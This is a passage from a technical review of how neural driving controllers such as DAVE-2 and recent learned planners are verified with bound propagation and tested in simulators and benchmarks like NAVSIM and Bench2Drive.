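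All these certificates require equations for how the system moves. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a drone benchmark in which the equations are a small network trained to approximate a two-dimensional drone. A proof about that network applies to a real drone only with a bound on the difference between the network and the drone, which is the same problem as with ε_m. A certificate for DAVE-2 would need an equation for how the next camera image follows from a steering command, and nobody has one for a public road.

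## Computed bounds on what a steering network can do

Even without a stability proof, bound propagation can compute a range that contains every steering command a network such as DAVE-2 could output for a given set of images. It passes the whole set through the network at once instead of testing images one by one, and it requires the trained weights but no driving.

### Pushing a range through two neurons

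Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, use an example small enough to do by hand. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Two neurons compute their sum and their difference, and the output z adds the neurons together:

y₁ = x₁ + x₂
y₂ = x₁ − x₂
z = y₁ + y₂

The simplest method keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Since y₁ and y₂ both range from −2 to 2, it returns −4 to 4 for z. The true range is −2 to 2, because x₂ cancels out and leaves z equal to 2x₁. The method overestimates the range because it doesn't account for the inputs y₁ and y₂ share, which prevent them from both being 2 at once. A better method, CROWN, bounds each neuron with linear formulas in the original inputs. This lets x₂ cancel, so CROWN returns the exact range.

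Adding a ReLU to each neuron brings the example closer to a real network. The true range of z is now 0 to 2, and the interval method returns 0 to 4. ReLU bends at zero, so no single linear formula fits it, and CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. For an input y between −2 and 2, the upper line is y/2 + 1, so

z ≤ (y₁/2 + 1) + (y₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The limit of 3 is better than 4 but still higher than the true maximum. A sound method can only err in this direction, so a network is always at least as safe as its bound indicates. Splitting the input ranges tightens the bound. If the program halves both ranges and bounds the four pieces separately, the highest limit falls to 2.5, and further splits bring it closer to 2.

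### Why bounds loosen

The excess grows with depth, because each layer's weights multiply the excess from the layer before. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this incidentally when they spread a verifier over two graphics processors (GPUs), which they did by using plain intervals in place of CROWN's formulas for some inner layers. For a two-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits, the change made practically no difference. For four layers the bounds moved by about 4 to 6 units, and for six layers they moved by more than 700, which left them correct but useless.

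A wider range of inputs also loosens the bounds, because it widens the gaps between ReLU and its upper line and creates new ones. If a neuron's input runs from −a to a, the gap is a/2 at its widest point. There is no gap if the input stays on one side of zero, because ReLU is a straight line there.

Splitting works well when only one or two inputs vary. For an image with 7,000 values, halving the range of each would produce 2^7000 pieces. Verifiers avoid this by splitting selectively, often by fixing a particular ReLU as on or off. But verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, so it has the same worst-case limit as checking a Lyapunov network.

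### Fog is not a small change to every pixel

Most verification research starts from one image and lets each pixel vary independently by up to a small amount ε. Several benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* set ε to 1/255, a single step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Fog and darkness change pixels together and by much larger amounts.

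Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that raising ε until the set contains a night-time image also adds images that no camera could form. Suppose the road has a brightness of 0.4 and the lane line 0.7. With an ε of 0.3, the set includes an image in which the line has vanished and an identical one has appeared a metre to the left. Any network that follows lane lines will steer wrongly on that image, so its failure doesn't show how it would drive at night.

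Ghalan and colleagues tried a physical formula for fog, in which contrast fades with distance and haze adds light. The steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's images than to the simulator's fog, although the two were fairly similar. The team also considered a collection of real photographs that pairs clear and bad weather, but the photographs in each pair come from separate drives, so the viewpoint and scene differ too.

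They settled on rendering each camera position twice in a simulator, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun, and blending the two images:

image(s) = clear image + s · (degraded image − clear image)

At s = 0 the image is clear, and at s = 1 the disturbance is at full strength. The set now has one unknown number, s, instead of thousands of unknown pixels, which makes it well suited to verification. Rain had to be left out because the simulator draws it partly at random, and two fixed images cannot capture that randomness.

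### Four networks on two roads

Ghalan and colleagues simulated a Tesla Model 3 with one forward camera in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each network steers five times a second, and a separate program holds the speed at 20 miles per hour (8.94 metres per second). One road is a highway loop that the car drives in both directions. The other is a 1.42-mile lap of an urban arterial road, whose tightest bends have a radius of 22 to 27 metres, about half the radius of the highway's tightest bends. The results exclude the arterial's two intersections, where the networks do not steer.

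Small networks are easier to verify but harder to train well, so the group first trained a larger DAVE-2-type network, the teacher, to imitate a path-following program. They used DAgger, which collects the program's corrections in situations that the network's own errors have produced. They then trained smaller networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's steering, and verified only the students. For each road, they trained a clear-trained student on clear images alone and a mixed-trained student on images that also included fog, night and low sun.

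The students range in size from 5,152 ReLU neurons for the clear-trained highway network to 101,888 for the mixed-trained arterial one. The group added capacity by widening layers instead of adding more of them, because extra depth at the same number of neurons made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide.

### From lane width to a steering tolerance

Whether a bound on steering is good enough depends on how much error the car can absorb. The simulated lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2.164 metres wide including its mirrors. A car in the middle of its lane therefore has this much room on each side:

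(3.500 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet

Suppose the steering angle is wrong by a constant small amount Δδ, in radians. A car with speed v and wheelbase L then turns at an unwanted rate of v · Δδ / L. After t seconds its heading is off by v · Δδ · t / L, and it moves sideways at v times that angle. Adding up the sideways movement over T seconds gives

sideways offset = v² · T² · Δδ / (2L)

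Here T is the time for which a steering error persists before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane because of it. Ghalan and colleagues set T to 1.85 seconds. With a wheelbase of 3.005 metres, the error that uses up all the room is

Δδ = 2 · 3.005 · 0.668 / (8.94² · 1.85²) = 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees

The network expresses steering as a fraction of the maximum angle, 70 degrees, so a tolerance of 0.84 degrees becomes 0.84 / 70 = 0.0120. A steering error of this size is equivalent to an unwanted curve with a radius of about 205 metres.

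This tolerance is a limit on lasting errors, and an error on a single image may do no harm if the next command reverses it. When the group compared the tolerance with the worst single image, the test rejected networks that drove cleanly, so they used an average instead. At each of many positions along the lap, the verifier computes how far the disturbance can shift the steering from its value on the clear image. It cuts the range of the disturbance's strength, s, into 16 pieces to keep the bounds tight (with four pieces, one case came out at 1.07 times the tolerance). It then averages the shifts over the lap, letting left and right shifts cancel and s differ from one position to the next. A case counts as certified if no choice of strengths can push the average beyond 0.0120 in either direction. Ghalan and colleagues stress that "certified" has no regulatory meaning here, and that such a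 bound could be only one part of a safety case.

### The sixteen cases

They drove three laps for each combination of road, network and condition, with the disturbance at full strength.

| Road and network | Condition | Simulated driving | Largest offset (limit 2.19 feet) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained | clear | stayed in lane | 0.91 | certified (vacuous) |
| Highway, clear-trained | fog | stayed in lane | 1.32 | certified |
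| Highway, clear-trained | night | left lane | over limit | not certified |
| Highway, clear-trained | low sun | left lane | over limit | not certified |
| Highway, mixed-trained | clear | stayed in lane | 0.39 | certified (vacuous) |
| Highway, mixed-trained | fog | stayed in lane | 0.37 | certified |
| Highway, mixed-trained | night | stayed in lane | 0.85 | certified |
| Highway, mixed-trained | low sun | stayed in lane | 0.54 | certified |
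| Arterial, clear-trained | clear | stayed in lane | 1.37 | certified (vacuous) |
| Arterial, clear-trained | fog | left lane | over limit | not certified |
| Arterial, clear-trained | night | left lane | over limit | not certified |
| Arterial, clear-trained | low sun | left lane | over limit | not certified |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | clear | stayed in lane | 1.30 | certified (vacuous) |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | fog | stayed in lane | 1.95 | not certified |
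| Arterial, mixed-trained | night | stayed in lane | 1.00 | not certified |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | low sun | stayed in lane | 2.19 | certified |

The four certificates for clear conditions are vacuous, and Ghalan and colleagues mark them as such. The method compares steering on each image with steering on the clear image, so in clear conditions there is no difference to measure. In ten of the other twelve cases, the bound agrees with how the network drove. For the highway network trained in clear conditions, the bound correctly separates fog, which the network can handle, from the two disturbances it can't.

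The exceptions are the mixed-trained arterial network in fog and at night, which drove cleanly but was not certified. This is not because the bounds are loose, since the group found specific patterns of strength along the road that push the average to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. The simulator uses the same strength along the whole road, and no single strength pushes the average over the tolerance. Real fog is patchy, but it is unlikely to form the pattern that pushes the steering the same way at every position.

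For the clear-trained arterial network, the average was higher at some intermediate strengths, which nobody drove, than at full strength. In fog, it was 0.69 of the tolerance at full strength but reached 1.01 at s = 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 at full strength but reached 1.87 at s = 0.60. A test at only the two ends of the range would have missed that the average exceeded the tolerance in both conditions. On the highway, no intermediate strength was worse than full strength.

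### How far to trust the certificates

Ghalan and colleagues attribute this network's lane departures in fog and low sun to the intermediate failures, but a worse result at s = 0.41 cannot be the reason, because the car drove at full strength, where the computed averages were well within the tolerance. The criterion seems to have missed these two failures, and the refusal to certify was right partly by luck.

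The most likely cause is that the error is averaged over a whole lap, while the tolerance describes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds. A lap of the arterial has 133 positions, each 1.6 seconds from the next. An error of ten times the tolerance that lasted 1.6 seconds would carry the car about 5 metres sideways, but it would add only 10/133 of the tolerance, less than a tenth, to the average. A moving average over a few seconds would match the physics better. Another possible cause is distribution shift, because once the car is off-centre, its images differ from the ones the verifier received.

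The criterion also treats all the room in the lane as available for errors caused by the disturbance, although a network that steers imperfectly in clear conditions already uses some of that room. The mixed-trained arterial network strayed up to 1.30 feet on clear images. It is certified for low sun and stayed in its lane there, but its offset of 2.19 feet used all the available room.

The group chose the 1.85-second horizon by looking at which highway laps left the lane. Agreement on the highway is therefore weak evidence, although every highway result would hold if the horizon changed by a factor of 1.7 across the range they tested. The arterial is a fairer test because they reused the value without refitting it, and the bound agreed with the driving in four of six cases. Some arterial results are sensitive to the horizon because the tolerance depends on its square. With 1.83 seconds instead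 of 1.85, the bound would no longer predict the fog failure at s = 0.41. With 1.5 seconds, roughly a human driver's reaction time to a surprise, the patterns that made the mixed-trained network fail would fall to about 0.8 of the tolerance.

Blending two images also does not reproduce an intermediate physical condition. In real fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. If dense fog leaves 1 percent of the contrast of a distant lane line, fog half as dense leaves 10 percent, but an equal blend of the clear and foggy images leaves about 50 percent. A blend of day and night resembles a double exposure. The failures at 0.41 and 0.60 therefore occur on images that the car might never encounter, and Ghalan and colleagues leave driving at such strengths to later work. The failures would be useful as a list of conditions to test first.

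Finding the worst combination of ten strengths at each of 133 positions would take only 1,330 runs of the network on stored images. Each position contributes separately to the average, so the worst combination is the worst strength at each position. The group argues that one bound covers more than a test programme ever could, because there are 10 to the power of 133 combinations, but this holds only for tests done by driving. Compared with the runs on stored images, bound propagation adds a guarantee for the strengths between those ten. That is worth a few minutes of computing per case, but it is a much smaller advantage than the one the group describes.

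The results are for steering at 20 miles per hour. The tolerance shrinks with the square of the speed, so at 60 miles per hour it would be less than a tenth of a degree over the same horizon. Retraining also matters. The group made sixteen more mixed-trained students for the arterial and tested them over 83 laps, with a stricter pass mark than the one in the table. None passed, and every student that reached the fog test failed it.

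### Putting the sensor into the proof

To prove that a vehicle stays out of danger over time, a verifier needs to know what the sensor will return after each movement. If the sensor is simple enough, this can be calculated from geometry. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) considers a robot that measures distances with laser beams (lidar) in a room whose obstacles have straight edges and known positions. As long as a given beam keeps hitting the same edge, its reading is a linear function of the robot's position. The paper divides the floor plan into regions where this holds for every beam, so within each region the sensor can be treated as one more linear layer in front of the network. A program can then check which regions the robot can reach from which others, and work backwards from the obstacles to find starting positions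 that never lead to a collision.

Cutting the space into 142,487 regions for a lidar with 298 beams took 87 seconds. Analyzing the network takes much longer. In a single region, finding every possible on-off pattern of the ReLUs took about two and a half hours for a network with 702 neurons in one hidden layer, and three and a half hours for a network with only 62 neurons across three hidden layers. The proof also assumes that the robot never changes its heading and that the lidar has no noise. It is not obvious how to extend the proof to cameras, because a pixel's brightness depends on light, paint and weather as well as on geometry.

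Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, study a controller that steers an aircraft along a runway using images from a camera on its wing. They replace the camera with a generator, a second network trained to produce such images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two values for other variation in the images, such as whether a painted dash is in view. Connecting the generator to the controller makes a single network that takes these four numbers as input instead of an image.

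Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, computed the range of steering commands in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. If the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the reachable cells shrink within 16 seconds to a small region near the centreline. The analysis cannot rule out that an aircraft leaves the runway if it starts near the edge and points outward.

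This is a proof about the closed loop, which Ghalan and colleagues do not have, but it relies on severe simplifications. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the controller received 8-by-16-pixel greyscale versions of the original 200-by-360-pixel colour images. The guarantee also covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues checked the generator's coverage by measuring the distance from each training image to the nearest image it could produce. The check showed that a generator they rejected missed large parts of the centreline. All 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and one 200-metre stretch of runway, so the check cannot reveal what is missing from those images, such as other weather.

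In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) apply the method to road scenes in which a car must brake for a stationary obstacle, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, 38 percent of which the 2024 paper had left open. With an existing generator of grey images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours, or about six weeks, on a high-end GPU. For colour images they built a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so that the proof covers a stated range of conditions. After 550 hours, verification with this generator had settled just over 80 percent of the cells.

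Their limits are of the same kind. Akinwande and colleagues state that there is no formal link between the generator and the camera it replaces, and their images come from a simulator. They also found that the more accurate vision network was harder to verify. With about 10 GPU-hours for each, they verified 120 cells for a small convolutional network and 10 for a larger one built on attention, the mechanism behind transformers. The larger network's distance estimates were off by 17 centimetres on average, compared with 38 for the smaller one.

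### How large a network verifiers can handle

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on the set of inputs and the type of layer as much as on the network's size. With one unknown input per image, Ghalan and colleagues bounded a convolutional network of about 100,000 neurons in minutes. When every pixel can vary slightly, verifiers can handle image classifiers with a few million parameters, though not reliably. On one seven-layer network in *VNN-COMP 2026*, with pixel changes of at most 2/255 and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the leading verifier ran out of time on 14 percent of the images. The competition's largest network has 138 million parameters, but it is tested on only 18 problems, and in some of these only one pixel changes. In the benchmark for vision transformers that classify images, the networks have at most 76,000 parameters, because its designers shrank them to make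 verification easier. One benchmark models a moving camera, but the movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre.

Memory is a practical obstacle to verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that a verifier needed about 1.5 gigabytes to store the slopes of the ReLU bounds for a network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, because it works on thousands of pieces at once.

A bound is also only as reliable as the program that computes it. In the 2026 competition, eight of thirteen tools, including the winner, returned at least one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organizers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Machine-checked proofs exist for some conventional software, such as the CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating-system kernel, but Ghalan and colleagues point out that these proofs deal with explicit rules, which a trained network does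 not have.

DAVE-2, with 250,000 parameters, is small enough for these methods, but it lacks a set of images that represents the roads it would meet. Current systems also lack such a set, and they are harder for these methods to handle. Many of the planners that Guan and colleagues survey use transformers, and verifiers bound attention layers poorly. The 10-billion-parameter versions of Alpamayo are about 70 times the size of the competition's largest network.

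## Simulation tests of end-to-end driving

Proofs and computed bounds cover very little of what a steering network does on a public road, so developers rely mainly on tests. The easiest test compares the network's steering with a human driver's on recorded images that were not used in training. A low error shows that the network imitates the driver well while the driver is in control, but it is poor evidence of where the car would go if the network were steering, because the recorded images do not change when the network makes a mistake.

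### How imitation errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on this problem that grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a network gives the wrong command with probability ε in the situations that an expert driver meets. On a recording of T steps, it makes T · ε mistakes on average. When the network itself drives for T steps, the expected number of extra mistakes can be as high as

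T² · ε

The square comes from distribution shift. In the worst case, one early mistake makes every later command wrong, so a mistake at any of the T steps can lead to up to T wrong commands.

Take an error rate of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, which is about 33 seconds at DAVE-2's 30 commands per second. The recording suggests one mistake. The bound allows 1,000, or a mistake at every step, so for these numbers it rules nothing out. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example with an exact answer. A program predicts a sequence, using each prediction as the input for the next, so one error makes everything after it wrong until a second error happens to reverse the first. The expected number of mistakes is

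T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

With the same numbers, this comes to about 284 mistakes in 1,000 steps and 4.7 in 100 steps, so a run ten times as long has about 60 times as many mistakes.

Driving is usually more forgiving than this, because a car that has drifted 20 centimetres can steer back. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound that allows for recovery:

u · T · ε

Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the network's own driving produces, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total number of mistakes if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert always recovers within five steps, an error rate of 0.001 leads to no more than five extra mistakes in 1,000 steps. But if a mistake puts the car in front of a lorry, even the expert cannot recover, and u can be as large as T.

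The artificial off-centre images in DAVE-2's training data address the same problem, but they teach the network to recover only from the shifts and rotations that the engineers added.

### Collecting corrections where the learner goes

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, a method that finds situations to train on by letting the network drive. The network first learns to imitate an expert's recorded drives. It then takes control, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the command they would have given. A new network trains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats.

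Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A very simple controller steered five times a second from images of 25 by 19 pixels. When it trained only on the expert's laps, more laps didn't help, because they were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about 1,000 images each, and never fell after fifteen. In a second game, the character trained by plain imitation kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped well before reaching them, so no recording showed what to do when standing right against one.

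DAgger's theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. It guarantees that one of the networks produced during training will have a low error on its own drives, provided that some single network could do well on all the collected situations. No network can do that if the camera doesn't show what the expert is reacting to. The proof also assumes a training loss with a single, well-defined minimum, which deep networks do not have.

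The need to let a half-trained network drive is also a practical difficulty. This is harmless in a simulator, where the expert can be a program, as it was for Ghalan and colleagues' steering networks. On a public road, the safety driver would have to intervene just as the most useful examples were about to appear.

### The right command for the wrong reason

A network can also fail in closed loop because of causal confusion, in which it copies a cue that merely accompanies the right action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can achieve a low error by braking whenever the light is on, but when it drives alone the light stays off because nobody has braked. If the engineers cover the dashboard,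 the network has to learn to brake when it sees a pedestrian ahead.

Giving a network more information can make it drive worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic video game that compared two networks, identical except that one also received the car's recent path. The network with the path predicted held-out human commands better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). Yet it drove about half as far, 145 against 269 in the experiment's units, and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had nearly twice as many collisions, but collisions varied so much between runs that this difference alone is weak evidence. The most likely explanation is that a driver's next command usually resembles the last one, so a network can score well on prediction by repeating what the driver just did.

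DAVE-2 avoids this problem because it receives a single image and has neither memory nor a speed reading, but most current planners receive the car's speed. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the "inertia problem", in which a network given the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. It also reports that fixes for one form of causal confusion have not been shown to work on another, and that some researchers attribute the failure to distribution shift instead. The explanation matters little for a safety argument, because in either case the network has low error on recordings but drives badly.

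More recordings of the same kind cannot solve the problem, because the dashboard light and the braking occur together in all of them. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by letting different versions act or by asking an expert about situations where the versions disagree. The method needs far fewer expert labels than DAgger, but it also requires a list of distinct inputs to switch on and off, which a camera image does not provide.

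### How DAVE-2's simulator worked

Before putting DAVE-2 on the road, Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA tested it in a closed-loop simulator built from recorded video instead of computer graphics. The video came from a human-driven car, and they marked the centre of the lane by hand in every frame because the driver had not always stayed there. The simulator showed the first frame to DAVE-2's neural network, which returned a steering command. A model of the car's motion calculated where that command would have taken the car, and the simulator warped the next frame to approximate the view from there. The network then steered from the warped frame, and the cycle repeated.

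The test routes came to about three hours and 100 miles of driving in Monmouth County, New Jersey, on highways, local roads and residential streets in varied light and weather. Whenever the simulated car was more than one metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back in the correct position. The engineers assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, long enough for a person to take over, re-centre the car and hand control back. They summarized a test as

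autonomy = (1 − interventions · 6 seconds / elapsed seconds) · 100

With each intervention counted as six seconds, ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90 percent. A score of 98 percent means that interventions take up 2 percent of the time, so the car needs one every 300 seconds on average. Over the whole three-hour test, that would be 36 interventions, or about one every 2.8 miles. The percentage makes the car seem much closer to unsupervised driving than it is. To go 100 minutes between interventions, the car would need a score of 99.9 percent.

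The formula counts every intervention equally, whether the car was drifting towards an empty verge or an oncoming bus. The one-metre limit is also generous. The car that Ghalan and colleagues simulated has 0.67 metres of room on each side in a 3.5-metre lane, so its mirror could be 33 centimetres over the line without triggering an intervention under DAVE-2's rule.

### What the warped video leaves out

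The warping relies on the same flat-ground assumption as the artificial training images. Suppose the camera is 1.4 metres above the road, and a point on a parked car ten metres ahead is 0.7 metres above it. A straight line from the camera through that point would reach flat ground 20 metres away, so the simulator treats the point as if it were at that distance. If the simulated car moves one metre sideways, the point should shift by 5.7 degrees in the image, but the simulator shifts it by only 2.9. Anything above the horizon, such as the top of a lorry, doesn't shift at all. The simulator is therefore most accurate for lane markings on a level road and least accurate for solid objects close to the car.

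The engineers also used this warping for training, so the network had already learned from images with the same distortions. A simulator that shares its errors with the training data can make a network look better than it is, and no one could tell from the simulated score alone.

The traffic was also recorded video, so a driver behind did not brake when the simulated car swerved, and an oncoming driver did not move over. The simulator tracked the car's distance from the centre of the lane, its heading and how far it had travelled, but did not measure collisions. A car that drifted 90 centimetres into a row of parked vehicles would not have triggered an intervention.

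With these limits, the simulator was a reasonable test of lane keeping on flat, quiet roads and an easy way to reject bad networks. It could not test how DAVE-2 would behave around other road users.

### Scoring a plan against a recording

Most current benchmarks test planned paths instead of single steering commands. In an open-loop test, the planner receives recorded sensor data and a program scores its plan, but the plan doesn't affect the data that follows. The traditional score is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took.

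*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared this distance with closed-loop driving scores for seven planners and found no significant relationship. UniAD, a 2023 planner widely used as a baseline, had the smallest distance (0.73 metres) but the second-worst driving score. Seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the paper mentions work at Waymo in which both measures improved as engineers scaled up a single design. Open-loop error may therefore help a company compare versions of its own planner, but it is a bad way to choose between different planners.

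NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, keeps the real recordings but replaces the distance with a score meant to reflect safety. The planner receives one moment from a real drive and plans the next four seconds. A program then simulates the car following that plan while the other vehicles move exactly as they did in the recording. The score for the scene is

NC · DAC · (5 · TTC + 2 · C + 5 · EP) / 12

NC drops to zero for a serious collision that is the planner's fault, and DAC drops to zero if the car leaves the drivable area. Either failure makes the whole score zero. The other terms are time to collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). A car that hit nothing and made no progress could still score 7/12, or 58 out of 100.

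Recent planners score almost as well as people. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) reports scores of 94.8 for human drivers and 93.8 and 93.7 for the best camera-based planners. But Löwens and colleagues also built a planner that scores 91.1 without seeing the scene. They replaced the camera input of DrivoR, one of the leading planners, with stored information from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. This information includes the road layout and how busy the place tends to be, but not the traffic or the colour of the lights at the time of the test.

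The planner still receives the recorded car's speed and acceleration. If the human driver was already braking for a red light, the planner can use the deceleration as a cue to keep braking for four seconds. This is the same kind of shortcut as the dashboard light, except that the benchmark provides it. The planner also drives more cautiously than the human driver did, which avoids many collisions over so short a time. A NAVSIM score in the low nineties is therefore weak evidence that a planner reacts to other road users.

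Löwens and colleagues also tested whether camera-based planners were memorizing places. They trained DrivoR without data from Pittsburgh and then tested it there on the second version of NAVSIM. The score rose from 39.0 to 42.7, which suggests that memorized locations are not the main explanation.

### Letting the planner drive

In Bench2Drive, the planner drives a car through CARLA, the simulator that Ghalan and colleagues used, and each action affects the planner's next sensor inputs. The benchmark has 220 short routes, five for each of 44 situations, such as a vehicle cutting in on a highway. The success rate is the share of routes the car completes with no violation other than driving too slowly. The driving score is the average of the route scores. Each route score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation, for example 0.5 for hitting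 a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

These penalties make the driving score a strange measure of safety. A planner that finished every route but hit one pedestrian on each would score 50, more than UniAD's 45.8.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70.0% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 | 60.0% |
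| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 | 42.4% |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 61.0 | 30.5% |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| DrivoR with memories instead of cameras | 91.1 | 34.7 | 9.5% |

The figures for the two versions of DrivoR come from Löwens and colleagues, who had to adapt the planner to Bench2Drive themselves. The rest come from Wang and colleagues, whose highest listed success rate is 71.4 percent, for a planner called DiffRefiner. Even DiffRefiner therefore commits a violation or fails to finish on more than a quarter of the routes.

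Wang and colleagues compared eight planners with scores on both benchmarks and found that the rankings largely agree, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean the same order). They conclude that NAVSIM is a useful stand-in for closed-loop tests. However, the planner in the last row of the table, which exploits the recorded car's speed, scores almost as well as SafeDrive on NAVSIM but only about half as well on Bench2Drive, where every scenario starts with the car standing still and its speed provides no useful information. The correlation is based on planners that researchers had already built, and it could weaken once they start optimizing for the NAVSIM score.

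Wang and colleagues also found that a planner's progress score on NAVSIM predicts its Bench2Drive driving score better than its collision score does. Their main example is SafeDrive, which has the best NAVSIM collision score of the eight planners but ranks fifth on Bench2Drive. They attribute its lower rank to penalties for slow driving. This is doubtful because they used a version of Bench2Drive that leaves slow driving out of the driving score, as *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) confirms. Timeouts could still account for some of the difference. A simpler possibility is that the planners' collision scores are too close together to predict much. All eight score between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on NAVSIM's measure of at-fault collisions.

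The choice of rules affects scores considerably. One planner, Hydra-NeXt, scores 65.9 when slow driving counts against it and 73.9 when it does not. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) identifies further flaws, including two ways in which the test software distorts the navigation instructions. These affect UniAD and another planner, VAD, by very different amounts, so their default scores are not comparable. The benchmark's comfort score mostly measures how long the car stands still, with a correlation of 0.97. In Löwens and colleagues' comparison, the planner with the highest comfort score, 86.9, has no cameras and completes 2.4 percent of the routes.

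An average success rate also doesn't show where a planner fails. According to *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), most planners do fairly well when merging into slow traffic or when another car cuts in on a highway. They do badly at crash sites, roadworks and junctions without traffic lights, and when they have to leave a parking space or give way to an emergency vehicle. Each situation has only five routes, so a single route changes its success rate by 20 percentage points. Even if a planner completed all 220 routes perfectly, its failure rate on similar routes could still be as high as about 1.4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That is far too high for a driverless car, because many of the routes are only about a hundred metres long.

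### Searching for failures

Fixed routes test only what their designers thought of, so an alternative is to have a program search for failures. An early example, *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018), altered real road images with blur, rain, fog, rotation and changes in brightness, and fed them to steering networks from a public competition. The altered images had no labels for the correct steering, so the program reported cases in which the steering changed too much, on the assumption that a little rain, for example, should hardly change it. It found thousands of these cases, some with errors large enough to cause a crash. To find unusual behaviour faster, it favoured combinations of changes that activated neurons that earlier tests had not.

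DeepTest worked on single images, so it couldn't show whether the next command would have corrected the error. In closed-loop simulation, a search can vary a whole scene. It might start with a car cutting in 20 metres ahead, measure how close the planner's car comes to hitting it, then adjust the starting gap and the other car's speed to bring the two cars closer together.

Several recent benchmarks use scenes designed to provoke failures. RealEngine, a simulator based on real scenes, adds cars that were not in the recording. In Löwens and colleagues' tests, DrivoR scored 88.2 on 14 ordinary scenes and 53.8 on 21 with added cars. The version that drove from memory dropped from 72.3 to 28.1, mainly because of collisions, so scenes with added cars are much better than ordinary ones at exposing a planner that ignores traffic. Guan and colleagues describe Fail2Drive, which runs each scenario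 twice, once in familiar conditions and once with a controlled change. Strong planners can do much worse in the changed run, a drop that their average scores don't show.

Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested the driving system UniAD in HUGSIM, another simulator based on real drives, to work out which part of it was failing. The easiest of HUGSIM's 436 scenarios have no added cars. In the others, added cars stand still, drive ahead, cross, approach head-on or steer straight at the planner's car. UniAD crashed in about two thirds of the scenarios. Look kept UniAD's perception, which detects objects and predicts their movement, but replaced its learned planner with sixteen conventional ones. Nine scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in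 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best replacement did so in 13.

In 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, the replacement planner finished the route using the same perception, so UniAD's planner must have caused those crashes. The other 151 remain unexplained, because when both planners crash, the cause could be poor perception or a situation neither can handle. The replacement did no better when another car steered straight at it, and some of those crashes may have been unavoidable. Diagnosing crashes this way is more useful for a safety case than the total score because it shows what to repair. It was possible only because UniAD exposes its detected objects, whereas DAVE-2 has none to pass to a replacement planner.

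A search can find failures, but it doesn't measure how often they would happen on the road. If 100 of 1,000 deliberately difficult scenes end in a crash, the crash rate on the road is not 10 percent. To estimate that rate, engineers would need data from real driving on how often each kind of scene occurs within the operational design domain. If a search finds no failures, the system may be safe or the search may have been poor. Computed bounds can establish whether the system fails between test points, but only for disturbances as simple as the blended fog in Ghalan and colleagues' work.

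### Simulators made from real drives

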